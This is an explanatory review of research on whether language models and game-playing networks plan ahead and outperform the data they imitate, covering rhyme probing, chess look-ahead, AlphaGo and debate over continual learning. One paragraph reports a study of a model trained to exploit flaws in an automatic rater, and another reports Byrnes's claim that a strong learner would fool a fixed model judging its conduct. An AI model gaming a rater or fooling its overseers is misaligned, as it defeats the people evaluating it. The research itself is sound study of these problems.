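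$$h' = h + 1.5\,(\bar h_{\text{pain}} - \bar h_{\text{sick}})$$

In one example, the first line ends in "a bird's wing", and the model normally continues "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When researchers steered it toward "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", which differs from the original from the third word on. In all 23 models, steering toward a different answer to a question also changed whether the model wrote "a" or "an" before the answer.

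To test whether the middle of a line prepares for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. The two studies measured different things, which could explain why this result seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen's. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and tested whether the new wording helped *more* than the old, while Maar and colleagues tested only whether the wording pointed toward the rhyme at all. Weak preparation would pass Maar and colleagues' test but fail Hanna and Ameisen's. A model could also pass Maar and colleagues' test by improvising, if it kept writing until a rhyming word happened to fit and ended the line there.

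The evidence also depends on where the researchers make the change. Maar and colleagues could alter the rhyme in every model by making a change at the last word of the first line. But the second line has to rhyme with that word, and the change may only alter the model's record of it. A model that improvised would then rhyme with the wrong sound too. The line break is a better place to test for a plan because it has no sound of its own. Changes there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

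Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared probing with patching at the line break in 14 models of up to 70 billion parameters. Their probes detected information about the coming rhyme there, and the signal grew stronger with model size in all three families. They then replaced the activations with those from a line that ended differently, for example in "fear" instead of "fright". The table gives the percentage of second lines that took the new rhyme when Ma and Rui patched all layers at once.

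| Model | Patched at the last word of the first line | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

In the ten models not in the table, patching at the line break worked at most 7 percent of the time. So the probes found the rhyme in places where almost none of the models used it, which is the error that interventions guard against. These models attend back to the earlier rhyme word when they produce the rhyme.

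In Gemma-3-27B, by contrast, the rhyme depends on the activations at the last word for roughly the first 30 of 62 layers, and on those at the line break after that. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads, the components that copy information from one token's position to another's. Each percentage comes from only five pairs of prompts with 20 attempts each, but the gap between 67% and 7% is too wide to be explained by chance. Size alone evidently doesn't produce the transfer, since the much larger Llama doesn't do it, and nobody knows why the two models differ.

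Ma and Rui also probed ordinary text. Their probes predicted words eight tokens ahead no better than guesses based on word frequency. Eight tokens is about the distance from the line break to the rhyme word. Models seem to store a later word mainly when the text requires one.

### Plans in programs and lists of numbers

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot poem to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model than Haiku. Gemma continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which completes the rhyme. No feature met their criteria for planning, and the features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. One model can therefore improvise a couplet that another model plans, and we can't tell from the poem which happened.

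The researchers then applied their method to 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve. It classed 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and left the other 36 unclassified. In one planned case, the model had to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. As it wrote the name of the list, "digits", at the start of its program, a feature for the later word "sort" was already active. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model began a different program, never sorted the digits, and failed the tests.

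Some of the 13 cases are less convincing. One involves a formula for tetrahedral numbers, $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$, and the supposed plan is for the 2 in the third factor. The earliest feature the method identifies is on the word "find" in the instructions, which comes before the description of what to find, so that feature can't be a plan for this formula. Suppressing it may just have disturbed the model's processing of the rest of the task.

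Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, reported the longest planning horizons, using probing alone. They had two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, guess the heights of 60 randomly chosen British adults in a row, and repeated this from 69 starting values. They then predicted later guesses from earlier activations. The predictions were much worse for guesses further ahead. But as a model's list grew longer, predictions of the guess three steps ahead improved, eventually accounting for nearly 80 percent of the variation in one model and close to 100 percent in the other.

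Yan and colleagues attribute this to the human prompt being slightly unfamiliar to the model, which makes its early plans unreliable until it is mostly reading its own text. That may be right, but repetition could also explain the result. The models always chose their most likely token, and a model that does this for long may fall into a repeating pattern, which a probe could read as easily as 0, 2, 4, 6. A close fit is also easy to get with only 69 lists and thousands of activations to predict from. Without an intervention, we can't tell whether the later guesses influenced the earlier ones.

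### Looking ahead in chess

Looking ahead has a precise meaning in chess, which makes it easier to test for. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The engine normally combines its network with a program that searches through possible continuations. The researchers tested the network without that program. The network takes in a position and gives a probability for each legal move after a single pass. It handles the 64 squares much as a language model handles tokens, so researchers can change what it stores on any one square.

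"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses 22,500 puzzles that the chess network Leela solves and a weaker version of it doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook checkmates on h4. If Leela looks ahead to the rook move, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though neither the knight nor the pawn moves to h4.

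The network's choice of first move depended partly on its activations at the square where the third move ends. The researchers changed a small detail of each position so that a different move became best, then copied the resulting activations into the original run, one square at a time. When they did this in the tenth layer for the third move's destination, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Apart from the changed square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square lowered the log odds by only 0.55, enough to lower 50 percent to 37 percent.

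Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Setting one number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe correctly predicted the destination of the third move 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The probe and intervention results agree here, as they did in only one of Ma and Rui's 14 language models.

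This version of Leela's network was trained to match the results of an earlier version's searches, so it is a case of distillation, like the small network that copied shortest routes. Chess positions vary far too much to memorise, and the network learned to look ahead on its own. Imitating a searcher can therefore produce look-ahead inside a single pass.

Training on outcomes can also produce internal planning. Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a reinforcement learning agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. According to Nainani and colleagues, Bush's team found internal states that encode the sequence of box moves needed to solve the puzzle.

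A network that looks ahead may not act on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the chess experiments on puzzles that Leela gets wrong and concluded that habits learned in training can override the look-ahead.

### Several futures, and a choice between them

Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play and did not test whether Leela compares it with others. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. He found faint traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move. He then picked 609 positions where two first moves were about equally good and led to different continuations, and where Leela gave each move a probability of roughly one half. When he disturbed the square of the third move in one continuation, Leela often became more likely to choose the first move of the other.

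This is the best evidence in these studies that a network represents two possible continuations at once and that both affect its choice. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them, because when two moves share nearly all the probability, anything that counts against one favours the other. Cruz also found that the main attention head appears to handle the two continuations independently, so Leela may evaluate each line separately and choose the one with the stronger signal. That would still be search in the broad sense, since the choice depends on where each move leads, but Cruz says he can't rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

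No study of a language model has shown even this much. Haiku had "rabbit" and "habit" active together, but nobody has shown that it compared the lines they would lead to and chose the better one. "Rabbit" may have won just because it was more strongly associated with carrots, and "habit" may have taken over because it was the next strongest candidate. Nainani and colleagues found two competing plans in the pretrained-only version of Gemma-2-2B. On the tetrahedral numbers, it had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula, and it followed the minus sign. When they suppressed the minus-sign feature, the model wrote the correct formula. Nothing suggests that it had compared where the two plans led.

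A better test would make one ending better or worse without changing how familiar it is, and check whether the plan switches. The cosine example with Haiku comes closest, because when the researchers changed the target, the step toward it changed too. But Haiku took that target from the prompt rather than choosing it by comparing it with others.

### What pretraining can produce

Training on next-token prediction rewards some planning, even without any reward for results in the world. Suppose that the text after "Someone who handles financial records is" continues with "an accountant" nine times in ten. A model that has already computed that "accountant" is the likely noun can give "an" a probability of 0.9, which adds 0.11 to the loss when "an" comes. A model that uses only the overall frequencies of "a" and "an" might give it 0.2, which adds 1.61.

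The experiments confirm that base models, which have had no further training, can plan. Maar and colleagues could steer the rhymes of both base and tuned models, although the effects were generally weaker in base models. Nainani and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma-2-2B the 24 programming tasks they had classified. It solved all 11 that the tuned version had improvised but only 7 of the 13 that the tuned version had planned, and it often planned toward the wrong word. They conclude that tuning refines an existing ability to plan. Venhoff and colleagues similarly found that outcome-based training mostly teaches a model when to use moves it already has, though the evidence from Nainani and colleagues comes from a single small model.

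Training on outcomes may still strengthen planning. During pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" receives a small penalty, and the text then supplies the correct "an". A model that writes its own text has to continue from its own "a", so it must either make a grammatical error or choose another noun. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training a model on its own text, as reinforcement learning does, puts more pressure on it to plan. None of these studies isolates the effect of outcome-based training, so this remains a reasonable guess.

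The plans that researchers have found in language models through interventions are also short. They cover a phrase, a line of verse or part of a program, while a written solution to a competition problem can run to thousands of tokens. A model can write its plan for such a long solution in its reasoning and refer back to it. It might also represent broader aims internally, such as a strategy for a proof, but a search for features that represent a single later word would probably miss them.

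Lindsey and colleagues found one broader aim, in a model other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in an automatic rater. For example, the rater was said to favour poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. One feature that represented these flaws was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only 1 of 100 when they removed the conversation format. Suppressing the features related to the flaws cut the probability of such a closing verse from about 48 to 12 percent. The model also had habits nobody had trained it to show, apparently because it had read that the rater liked them. This is closer to pursuing a result than planning a rhyme is, but the researchers already knew which aim to look for.

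## Game-playing models that outperform the players they copied

Looking inside a network can show how it picks a word or a move, but not whether its picks can be better than those of the people it learned from. Games suit that question because a player's strength is a number. In the Elo rating system and its relatives, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent should score on average

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

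points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 500 gives 0.95. Researchers can train a model only on players below some rating and then check whether it plays above that rating. One caution is that ratings from different pools of players aren't comparable, so most of the numbers below mean something only within their own study.

### Chess models trained on weak players

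Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, ran this test with about a billion human chess games from the website Lichess. They trained three networks, each on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each network had 50 million parameters and learned as a language model does, by predicting the next character in the written record of a game. The researchers gave the networks no view of the board, no rules and no player ratings. To measure each network's strength, they had it play 300 games against weakened versions of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

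The results depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. A temperature of $\tau$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/\tau$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A low temperature is therefore the token-by-token sharpening that Karan and Du used for comparison. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move with the probability it assigns to the players making that move. Near zero, it almost always plays the move with the highest probability.

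At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. They exceeded the rating limits of their training data only at low temperatures. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed its limit at any temperature.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 cannot outperform the best player it copied. If every player is equally likely to have made any given move, the imitator plays as though it picked a player at random for each move. For example, if three players find the best move 50, 60 and 70 percent of the time, the imitator finds it 60 percent of the time.

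### Why a vote can beat every voter

Lowering the temperature works like taking a vote. Suppose eleven players each find the best move 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least six of them find it is

$$\sum_{j=6}^{11}\binom{11}{j}\,0.6^{\,j}\,0.4^{\,11-j}\approx 0.75$$

so the majority is right 75 percent of the time, although no single player does better than 60. With 101 such players, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time.

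A network trained on millions of games learns, in effect, how often a very large group of players chooses each move. Suppose a position has only two plausible moves, and the network learns to give the better one a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4. It plays the better move 69 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 84 percent of the time at 0.25, and practically always at 0.001. This improvement requires no new knowledge of chess, because the probabilities already reflected the players' preference for the better move.

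The calculation fails if the players make the same mistakes. Suppose that half of all positions are easy, and each player gets them right 90 percent of the time. The other half contain a trap that each player avoids only 30 percent of the time. Each player is then right 60 percent of the time overall. A majority vote of eleven players gets nearly all the easy positions right but only 8 percent of the traps, for an overall score of 54 percent. A low-temperature imitator of all the players gets the easy positions right but falls into every trap, so it scores 50 percent, worse than any player it copied.

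Chess blunders by weak players seem to be mostly of the first kind. Zhang and colleagues tested the network trained on players rated up to 1000. Lowering its temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23 to 30 percent. The chance of winning rose by an average of only about 2 percentage points per move, but most of that gain came from a few positions where the improvement was much larger. This is consistent with weak players making reasonable moves until a blunder decides the game, and with different players blundering in different places.

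The same idea may explain why the effect disappeared at 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player with slips. If so, the 2000-rated player knows something that most 1500-rated players don't, and a vote among 1500-rated players wouldn't supply it. In support of this, they found that players' choices in the same position varied less as the cap rose, though they could measure this only in positions that occur often, mainly openings and endgames. Another possible explanation is that all three networks stopped at around 1500 because that is about as well as a small network can play without being given the board position.

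They also warn that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

### Choosing and combining experts

Besides voting, an imitator can beat its teachers by choosing the right expert for each question or by combining what different experts know. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested all three methods on a network of linked facts about fictional people and places, so that no model could have been trained on them before. Simulated experts, each with a mixture of true and false beliefs, generated the training text.

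In a test of averaging out errors, each expert knew only 20 percent of the facts and had a random wrong belief about each of the others. A model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80 percent of questions correctly. For a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the truth while the other 80 held many different wrong beliefs, so the truth was the most common answer even without a majority.

Choosing the right expert can work even when the ignorant all believe the same thing, provided that people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90 percent of the time and about cryptography 30 percent, and a cryptographer the reverse. On questions divided equally between the two subjects, each is right 60 percent of the time. If each of them writes nine-tenths of the text on their own subject, a model that copies the text as it stands is right $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.3$,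 or 84 percent of the time, on both. For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues show that a model can beat both in this way only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a-r_b)(g_a-g_b)\big]>0$$

where $r$ is how well an expert does on a question and $g$ is the expert's share of the text about it. In words, whoever knows more about a question must tend to write more about it. In their experiment, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1 percent of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they kept mostly to their own subjects.

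Combining knowledge was much harder. One expert might know which town an author comes from, and another which province the town is in, but neither knows the author's province. A model with a billion parameters answered 34 percent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for a simple guess based on which names occur together. When the model could write down the town first, its accuracy rose above 60 percent. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing down the town splits a question no expert could answer into two that individual experts could. This is one way written reasoning can help an imitator outperform everyone it learned from, without training on outcomes. Abreu and colleagues say their scheme doesn't cover discovering skills that none of the experts had.

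A model trained to imitate players may have learned more than its moves reveal. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a network that predicts what a human chess player of a given rating would do. They collected over a million positions in which it blunders when set to the lowest rating but finds the best move when set to a high one. Probes could read 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from its activations with about 96 percent accuracy, and this hardly changed with the rating. The researchers then retrained only the last layer, 8 percent of the parameters, to give the best move. At the lowest settings, accuracy on new positions of this kind rose from 14 to 83 percent. Maia-2's bad moves were therefore a poor guide to what it had learned, though it had not surpassed the players it copied, because it had learned from strong players as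 well as weak ones.

### Search stored in a network

The strongest imitators in chess learn from a chess engine rather than from people. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took the positions from 10 million human games and had the engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, spending a twentieth of a second on each. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. To play, the network evaluates each legal move once and picks the one with the highest value, without examining the moves that could follow.

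The network reached a rating of 2895 in blitz (fast chess) against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid that label in *Beyond Search-Imitation*. Online ratings are well above in-person ratings, and nobody has tested such networks at slow time controls. Against other programs, the same network's rating was only 2299.

The network solved 95 percent of the 10,000 puzzles in one test, and only about 1 percent of the positions had appeared in its training data, so it was not repeating memorised moves. Its teacher was Stockfish, which estimates the value of positions by searching through continuations, rather than the people whose games supplied the positions. With the same twentieth of a second per move, Stockfish was rated 2713 against other programs, about 400 points above the network. Ruoss and colleagues do not expect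 this method to outperform its teacher by much.

This experiment is therefore a much larger version of the one in which a small network copied shortest routes, though such a network may also look ahead internally, as Leela does. It is no evidence that models trained to copy people play better than those people.

Miłosz and colleagues say that all the networks that play strongly without a search program learned from a stronger, slower teacher. They tried to improve the best of these networks, a version of Leela, by having it play against itself without search and rewarding it for results. Its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 percent, but its playing strength barely changed. Nearly all the new solutions were moves the network had already ranked second or third, and none were moves it had originally given a probability below about 5 percent. This looks a lot like the sharpening that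 researchers found in language models after outcome-based training, except that this network had originally learned by imitating a search.

### AlphaGo

DeepMind's Go programs allow a cleaner comparison, because their developers measured imitation, learning from results and search separately. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network on 160,000 games between strong amateurs, ranked 6 to 9 dan on an online server. It learned to predict 57 percent of their moves. Playing alone, the network rated 1517, about 400 points below two programs that held a 6-dan rank on the same server, so it was weaker than the players it had learned to imitate.

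They then copied this network and trained the copy on game results. Over one day, the copy played 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself, and after each game the training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The trained copy beat the imitator in more than 80 percent of games, a lead of at least 240 Elo points.

Search added much more. AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. At each position in the tree, the program takes the move with the highest value of

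$$Q + c\,\frac{P}{1+N}$$

In each simulation, the program chooses the move with the highest score, which in simplified form is $Q + cP/(1+N)$. $Q$ is the average result of earlier simulations that went through the move, $P$ is the probability that the imitating network gives it, $N$ is the number of times it has been visited, and $c$ sets how much the second term counts. A move with a $P$ of 0.4 that has had seven visits gets the same bonus from the second term as an unvisited move with a $P$ of 0.05. The program therefore starts with moves a person would consider and switches to others if those turn out badly. After many simulations, it plays the move it has visited most.

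AlphaGo evaluated a new position by playing the game out to the end with a small, fast network and by using a value network to predict the winner. The table gives ratings from the 2016 tournament.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Imitating network alone | 1517 |
| Imitating network with search and fast playouts | 2416 |
| The same with the value network added | 2890 |
| The same on many machines | 3140 |
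| Fan Hui, European champion | 2908 |

In the second row, both networks had learned only by predicting human moves. Searching with them added 900 points, because every simulated game ended in a position that could be scored under the rules. The value network in the third row had learned from games that the reward-trained network played against itself, so that row also reflects learning from results.

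AlphaGo's search worked better with suggestions from the network trained to imitate people than with those from the network trained on game results, even though the second network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while training on results concentrates on a single best one. Language models' outputs also become less varied after outcome-based training.

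### Learning without human games

AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind, 2017) started from random play and used no human games. In each position, it ran a search of 1,600 simulations guided by its current network. DeepMind then trained the network to match the search's choice of move and to predict who won the game. A better network made the next search better, and DeepMind repeated this cycle over 4.9 million games in three days. The program then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

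The network in this loop also learns by imitation, but it imitates a search that is always somewhat stronger than the network itself, so the search improves as the network does.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. The network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. After longer training, the self-taught network had an Elo rating of 3055 without search, close to the 3144 of the full program that had beaten Fan Hui. With search, it reached 5185. It came to prefer some corner sequences that were new to professional players.

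Human data isn't necessary in Go, but these results don't show that starting from it does lasting harm. Another version, AlphaGo Master, used the newer training method together with human games and hand-designed inputs. It won all 60 of its online games against top professionals and had a rating of 4858. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 games to 11, so starting from human games may have made Master weaker, but it didn't keep Master at human level. Master's training is also closer than Zero's to that of a language model that is pretrained and then trained on outcomes.

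AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. It examined 80,000 chess positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), so its network's evaluations had replaced a great deal of search. But AlphaZero still needed some search. In the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, it rated 2470 with 400 simulations per move and 1777 when it played its network's top-ranked move without searching.

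*CHSM8* (2026) describes a transformer by Schultz and colleagues that reaches grandmaster level in chess either by using an external search program or by writing out the search itself as text.

### The ceiling in games and elsewhere

If a model only imitates people and plays at low temperature, the best it can do in a familiar position is play the move they choose most often. That can make it much stronger than any one of them, but it won't find moves that nearly all of them overlook. The Go programs that got past this limit did so by trying moves and seeing who won.

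Both steps are unusually easy in a game because the rules determine exactly what each move leads to and who wins. AlphaGo Zero ran more than a trillion simulations in three days of training, assuming about 150 moves a game. Drug trials can't be run on that scale, and people may still disagree about the effects of a new law ten years after it passes.

Even in chess, a result that is easy to check can be the wrong one to train on. When Miłosz and colleagues trained one copy of their network only on puzzles, it improved at puzzles more than any other version but lost about 260 points of playing strength. Chess researchers can easily discover such a loss by having the network play a few hundred games, but a company that trains a model on exam questions has no equally good way to measure the judgement the model may be losing.

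Voting may also help less outside games. Abreu and colleagues note that people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions, and a low temperature makes a model repeat them more reliably.

However, results from games may understate what imitation can do with text. Online chess players move under time pressure, even in positions they don't understand, and the game record includes every blunder. Writers can choose their subject, discard failed attempts and publish only the one that worked. A model trained on human writing therefore has better material to copy than one trained on the moves of 1000-rated players, and it can combine the knowledge of far more specialists.

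## Whether a model can go beyond the concepts in its training text

A model that combines the knowledge of thousands of specialists may answer questions that none of them could, but it still uses their concepts. People also invent new concepts. Nobody had the idea of a matrix in 1800, but within a few generations whole fields depended on it. Byrnes argued in 2026 that imitation can't give a model this ability. In his view, a language model can copy what people know at a given moment, but not the process by which they come to know more.

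### The sealed box

Byrnes imagines locking a large group of brilliant people in a building for a hundred years, with a virtual world to explore and no news from outside. They would develop new sciences and new schools of philosophy. He thinks today's kind of language model would produce nothing comparable. He sees no such gap over a single minute, because people can't learn much in a minute either.

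Over the century, the people's brains would have changed. Byrnes calls this continual learning, and his other examples are AlphaZero and a 2013 program that learned to play Atari video games. In each case, a rule keeps changing the stored numbers or connections that determine what the system does. New learning builds on earlier learning, and the system acquires skills that nobody showed it. Writing down new facts achieves much less, which is why a fifteen-year-old with excellent notes still can't do the work of someone with twenty years in the field.

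A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. Anything it learns later has to be stored in its context window (the text it can read at one time) and in the activations it computes from that text.

Byrnes doubts that a transformer, the usual network design for language models, could learn to imitate learning itself. In his example, a transformer learns to predict the Atari program's moves while the program improves over a million steps. Its developers then freeze its parameters and have it continue playing. The Atari program would keep improving for millions more steps, but Byrnes expects that the transformer would not, because it would have to reproduce with activations alone what the program achieved by changing its own parameters millions of times. A perfect predictor with unlimited computing power could do this because its calculations could cover every possible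 program, including the Atari program, but a transformer is limited to what its forward passes can compute.

Some readers objected that this is a limit of transformers rather than of imitation. People in 30,000 BC had descendants who invented writing, so a perfect imitation of those people would eventually lead to writing too. That seems right, and Byrnes accepts it for his ideal predictor. So his argument is a prediction about which parts of human behaviour today's networks can copy.

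The experimental evidence is thin. Laskin and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on records of reinforcement learning agents improving at simple tasks, and reported that the transformers then improved in a similar way with their parameters frozen. Byrnes suspects that such transformers mostly learn the agents' solutions, just as someone who watches a friend take twenty tries to beat a video game opponent may then need only two, without having learned anything about how to learn. He proposes cutting off the records before the agent reaches its best performance and checking whether the transformer goes past that point. One reader trained a small recurrent network to imitate a simple rule for choosing among slot machines. After training on runs of 50 steps, the network kept learning successfully up to step 100. But the rule only requires tracking how often each machine has been tried and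 what it paid. That information fits easily into a network's activations, though twenty years of experience might not.

### Linear algebra in a prompt

Somebody could run Byrnes's other thought experiment. Developers would train a model on text from before linear algebra existed, or on modern text stripped of everything that depends on linear algebra. They would then put linear algebra textbooks in its prompt and ask hard questions whose answers aren't in the books. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail, and that adding the notes of the mathematicians who invented the subject wouldn't help.

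His reason is that the concepts build on one another. A matrix is a table of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. An eigenvector of a matrix is a list that the matrix only multiplies by some number, as in

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\3\end{pmatrix}=3\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

To follow a sentence about eigenvectors, you have to understand how a matrix multiplies a list. A student takes weeks to learn this, and each chapter makes the next one easier because her brain has changed. A model's parameters don't change as it reads, so it has to make sense of the whole subject again for every token, within one forward pass. Information also moves only up through the layers, so if the model works something out in its seventh layer while reading one sentence, its fourth layer can't use it when the model reads the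 next.

A critic asked whether people whose memories lasted only an hour might still make discoveries if they kept obsessive notes. Byrnes thinks they couldn't. He imagines a series of able adults from before linear algebra existed, each of whom works for one hour and leaves notes for the next. Learning the subject takes much longer than an hour, so none of them would ever learn enough to add to it.

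### Notes and stored activations

The main reply is that written reasoning gives a model more serial steps than one pass allows. A model with 60 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can run through as many as 600,000 layers in sequence. It can write something worked out in its upper layers as a plain explanation, which its lower layers can then process in later passes.

Another part of the reply is that stored activations could serve the same purpose as updated weights. A transformer stores some of its activations for every token in the context and uses them when it processes later ones. Suppose it writes a good explanation of what a matrix does. By the full stop at the end, its early layers might hold a compact representation of the new concept. The model could then look this up when processing later tokens, much as it looks up facts in its parameters.

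Byrnes answers that the model's notes are just more textbook material. The books in the prompt already explain matrices well, and if the model can't understand those explanations within a single pass, it won't understand its own either. Another reader pointed out that what the early layers store has been processed by only those few layers. Anything computed in deeper layers has to be passed on through the choice of a single token, which carries at most 16 or 17 bits.

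The critic who argued for notes conceded that current models are bad at this and that pretraining might not build the necessary mechanisms. Outcome-based training could build them, though inefficiently, by rewarding the model when it notices it has misunderstood something and writes an explanation better suited to its own early layers. The critic also doubted that automating AI research would require anything as deep as inventing linear algebra, since the field already has well-developed concepts and plenty of easy discoveries left.

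Whether a model can go beyond the concepts in its training text depends largely on how much it has to understand to write one useful token. To check the eigenvector above, it only has to find the rule for multiplying a matrix by a vector and then write $2+1=3$ and $1+2=3$. A model that wasn't trained on linear algebra could probably answer many questions this way, one small step at a time. Byrnes accepts that a model could in principle carry out any computation by following written rules, but he doesn't count this as understanding and thinks it's an unrealistic way to make progress in a field. His argument is stronger for the harder task of choosing which idea to try next, because a mathematician's sense of what is promising is difficult to write down.

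Byrnes also thinks that models' behavior in practice fits his view that they are good at using concepts from pretraining and bad at acquiring others. Some people doing very original work report that models get confused and fall back on familiar ideas, and models struggle with large private codebases unlike anything on the internet. A reader replied that ten years ago the same reasoning would have ruled out a model doing eight hours of a programmer's work, which involves learning an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes answered that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do those tasks by recombining what they already knew. That may be true, but it makes his claim hard to test with ordinary work, since almost any success can count as recombination. He also wrote that models had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks in mathematics, a claim that needs checking against the open problems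 models have solved since.

### Retraining on the model's own work

If the context window is too small to hold a new field, developers could put the new knowledge into the model's parameters. They could train the model's successor on the best of what the model wrote, as a critic proposed to Byrnes. One reader estimated that a model with a context of ten million tokens could take in about as much text before each round of training as a teacher speaks in a year. Other researchers have built networks that read a document and directly produce a small set of parameter changes, without a slow training run.

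Byrnes's objection was that mistakes would build up from round to round. Suppose a new field needs fifty ideas, each resting on the one before, and 95 percent of the model's ideas are sound. If it keeps every idea, the chance that all fifty are sound is

$$0.95^{50}\approx 0.08$$

If a test removes 90 percent of the unsound ideas and none of the sound ones, 99.5 percent of the remaining ideas are sound, and the chance rises to about 77 percent.

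A critic replied that random mistakes needn't accumulate and that the successor might be capable enough to catch the systematic ones. If the first models are reasonable enough, each generation could correct the biases of the last. The calculation does assume that nobody goes back to fix an early error, though real scientists do go back. But a model can't catch an error without evidence of it, so models in a box with nothing to check against would not detect a bias that every generation shares.

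So Byrnes thinks a process that works for centuries must test ideas against something other than the model's own opinion. He says this reintroduces selection by results, because whatever decides which ideas to keep acts as an objective, and the influence of human text shrinks toward nothing as new material accumulates. Another reader pointed to a new system that seemed to make mathematical progress in such a loop. Byrnes noted that it relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, while people did mathematics for thousands of years without such a program.

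This is his best argument about where new abilities come from. If it is right, any model that kept inventing fields would be partly a product of search, even if every update trained it to imitate text. The argument is less informative about what such a model would pursue. A proof checker selects true theorems, but a model trained on those theorems needn't have any goals. Predicting the results of real experiments could also serve as the test, although something still has to choose the experiments.

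One optimist suggested repeating training in good character between rounds, to keep the model's values human-like as it learned. Byrnes replied that this training works because, in human text, someone who promises to be honest usually is. He argued that there is less reason to rely on that connection as the model's parameters move further from human text. If a fixed older model judged the new one's conduct instead, he said, a strong learner would find ways to fool it. Both sides acknowledged that nobody has built the systems they were discussing.

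### Python for a model from 1930

Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, but several groups have trained models only on old text and tested them on later ideas. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a study of how such models could help research on the human mind, cites several examples. It notes that telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1930 doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, which is why the groups train from scratch.

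The best known is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and law reports. The team also trained a second model of the same design on modern web text. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the project's page of released models, both used the same amount of training compute.

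Levine and colleagues tested pairs of old-text and web-trained models of different sizes on short programming problems in Python, a language from 1991. The prompt contained a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and each model had 100 attempts at each problem. The old-text models did far worse than the web-trained models, whose training text included code, but they improved slowly and steadily with scale. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt.

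In the most interesting success, the prompt included a cipher function that moves each letter five places forward in the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "hfy". The model had to write the decoding function, and it did so by copying the first function and changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understood inverse functions.

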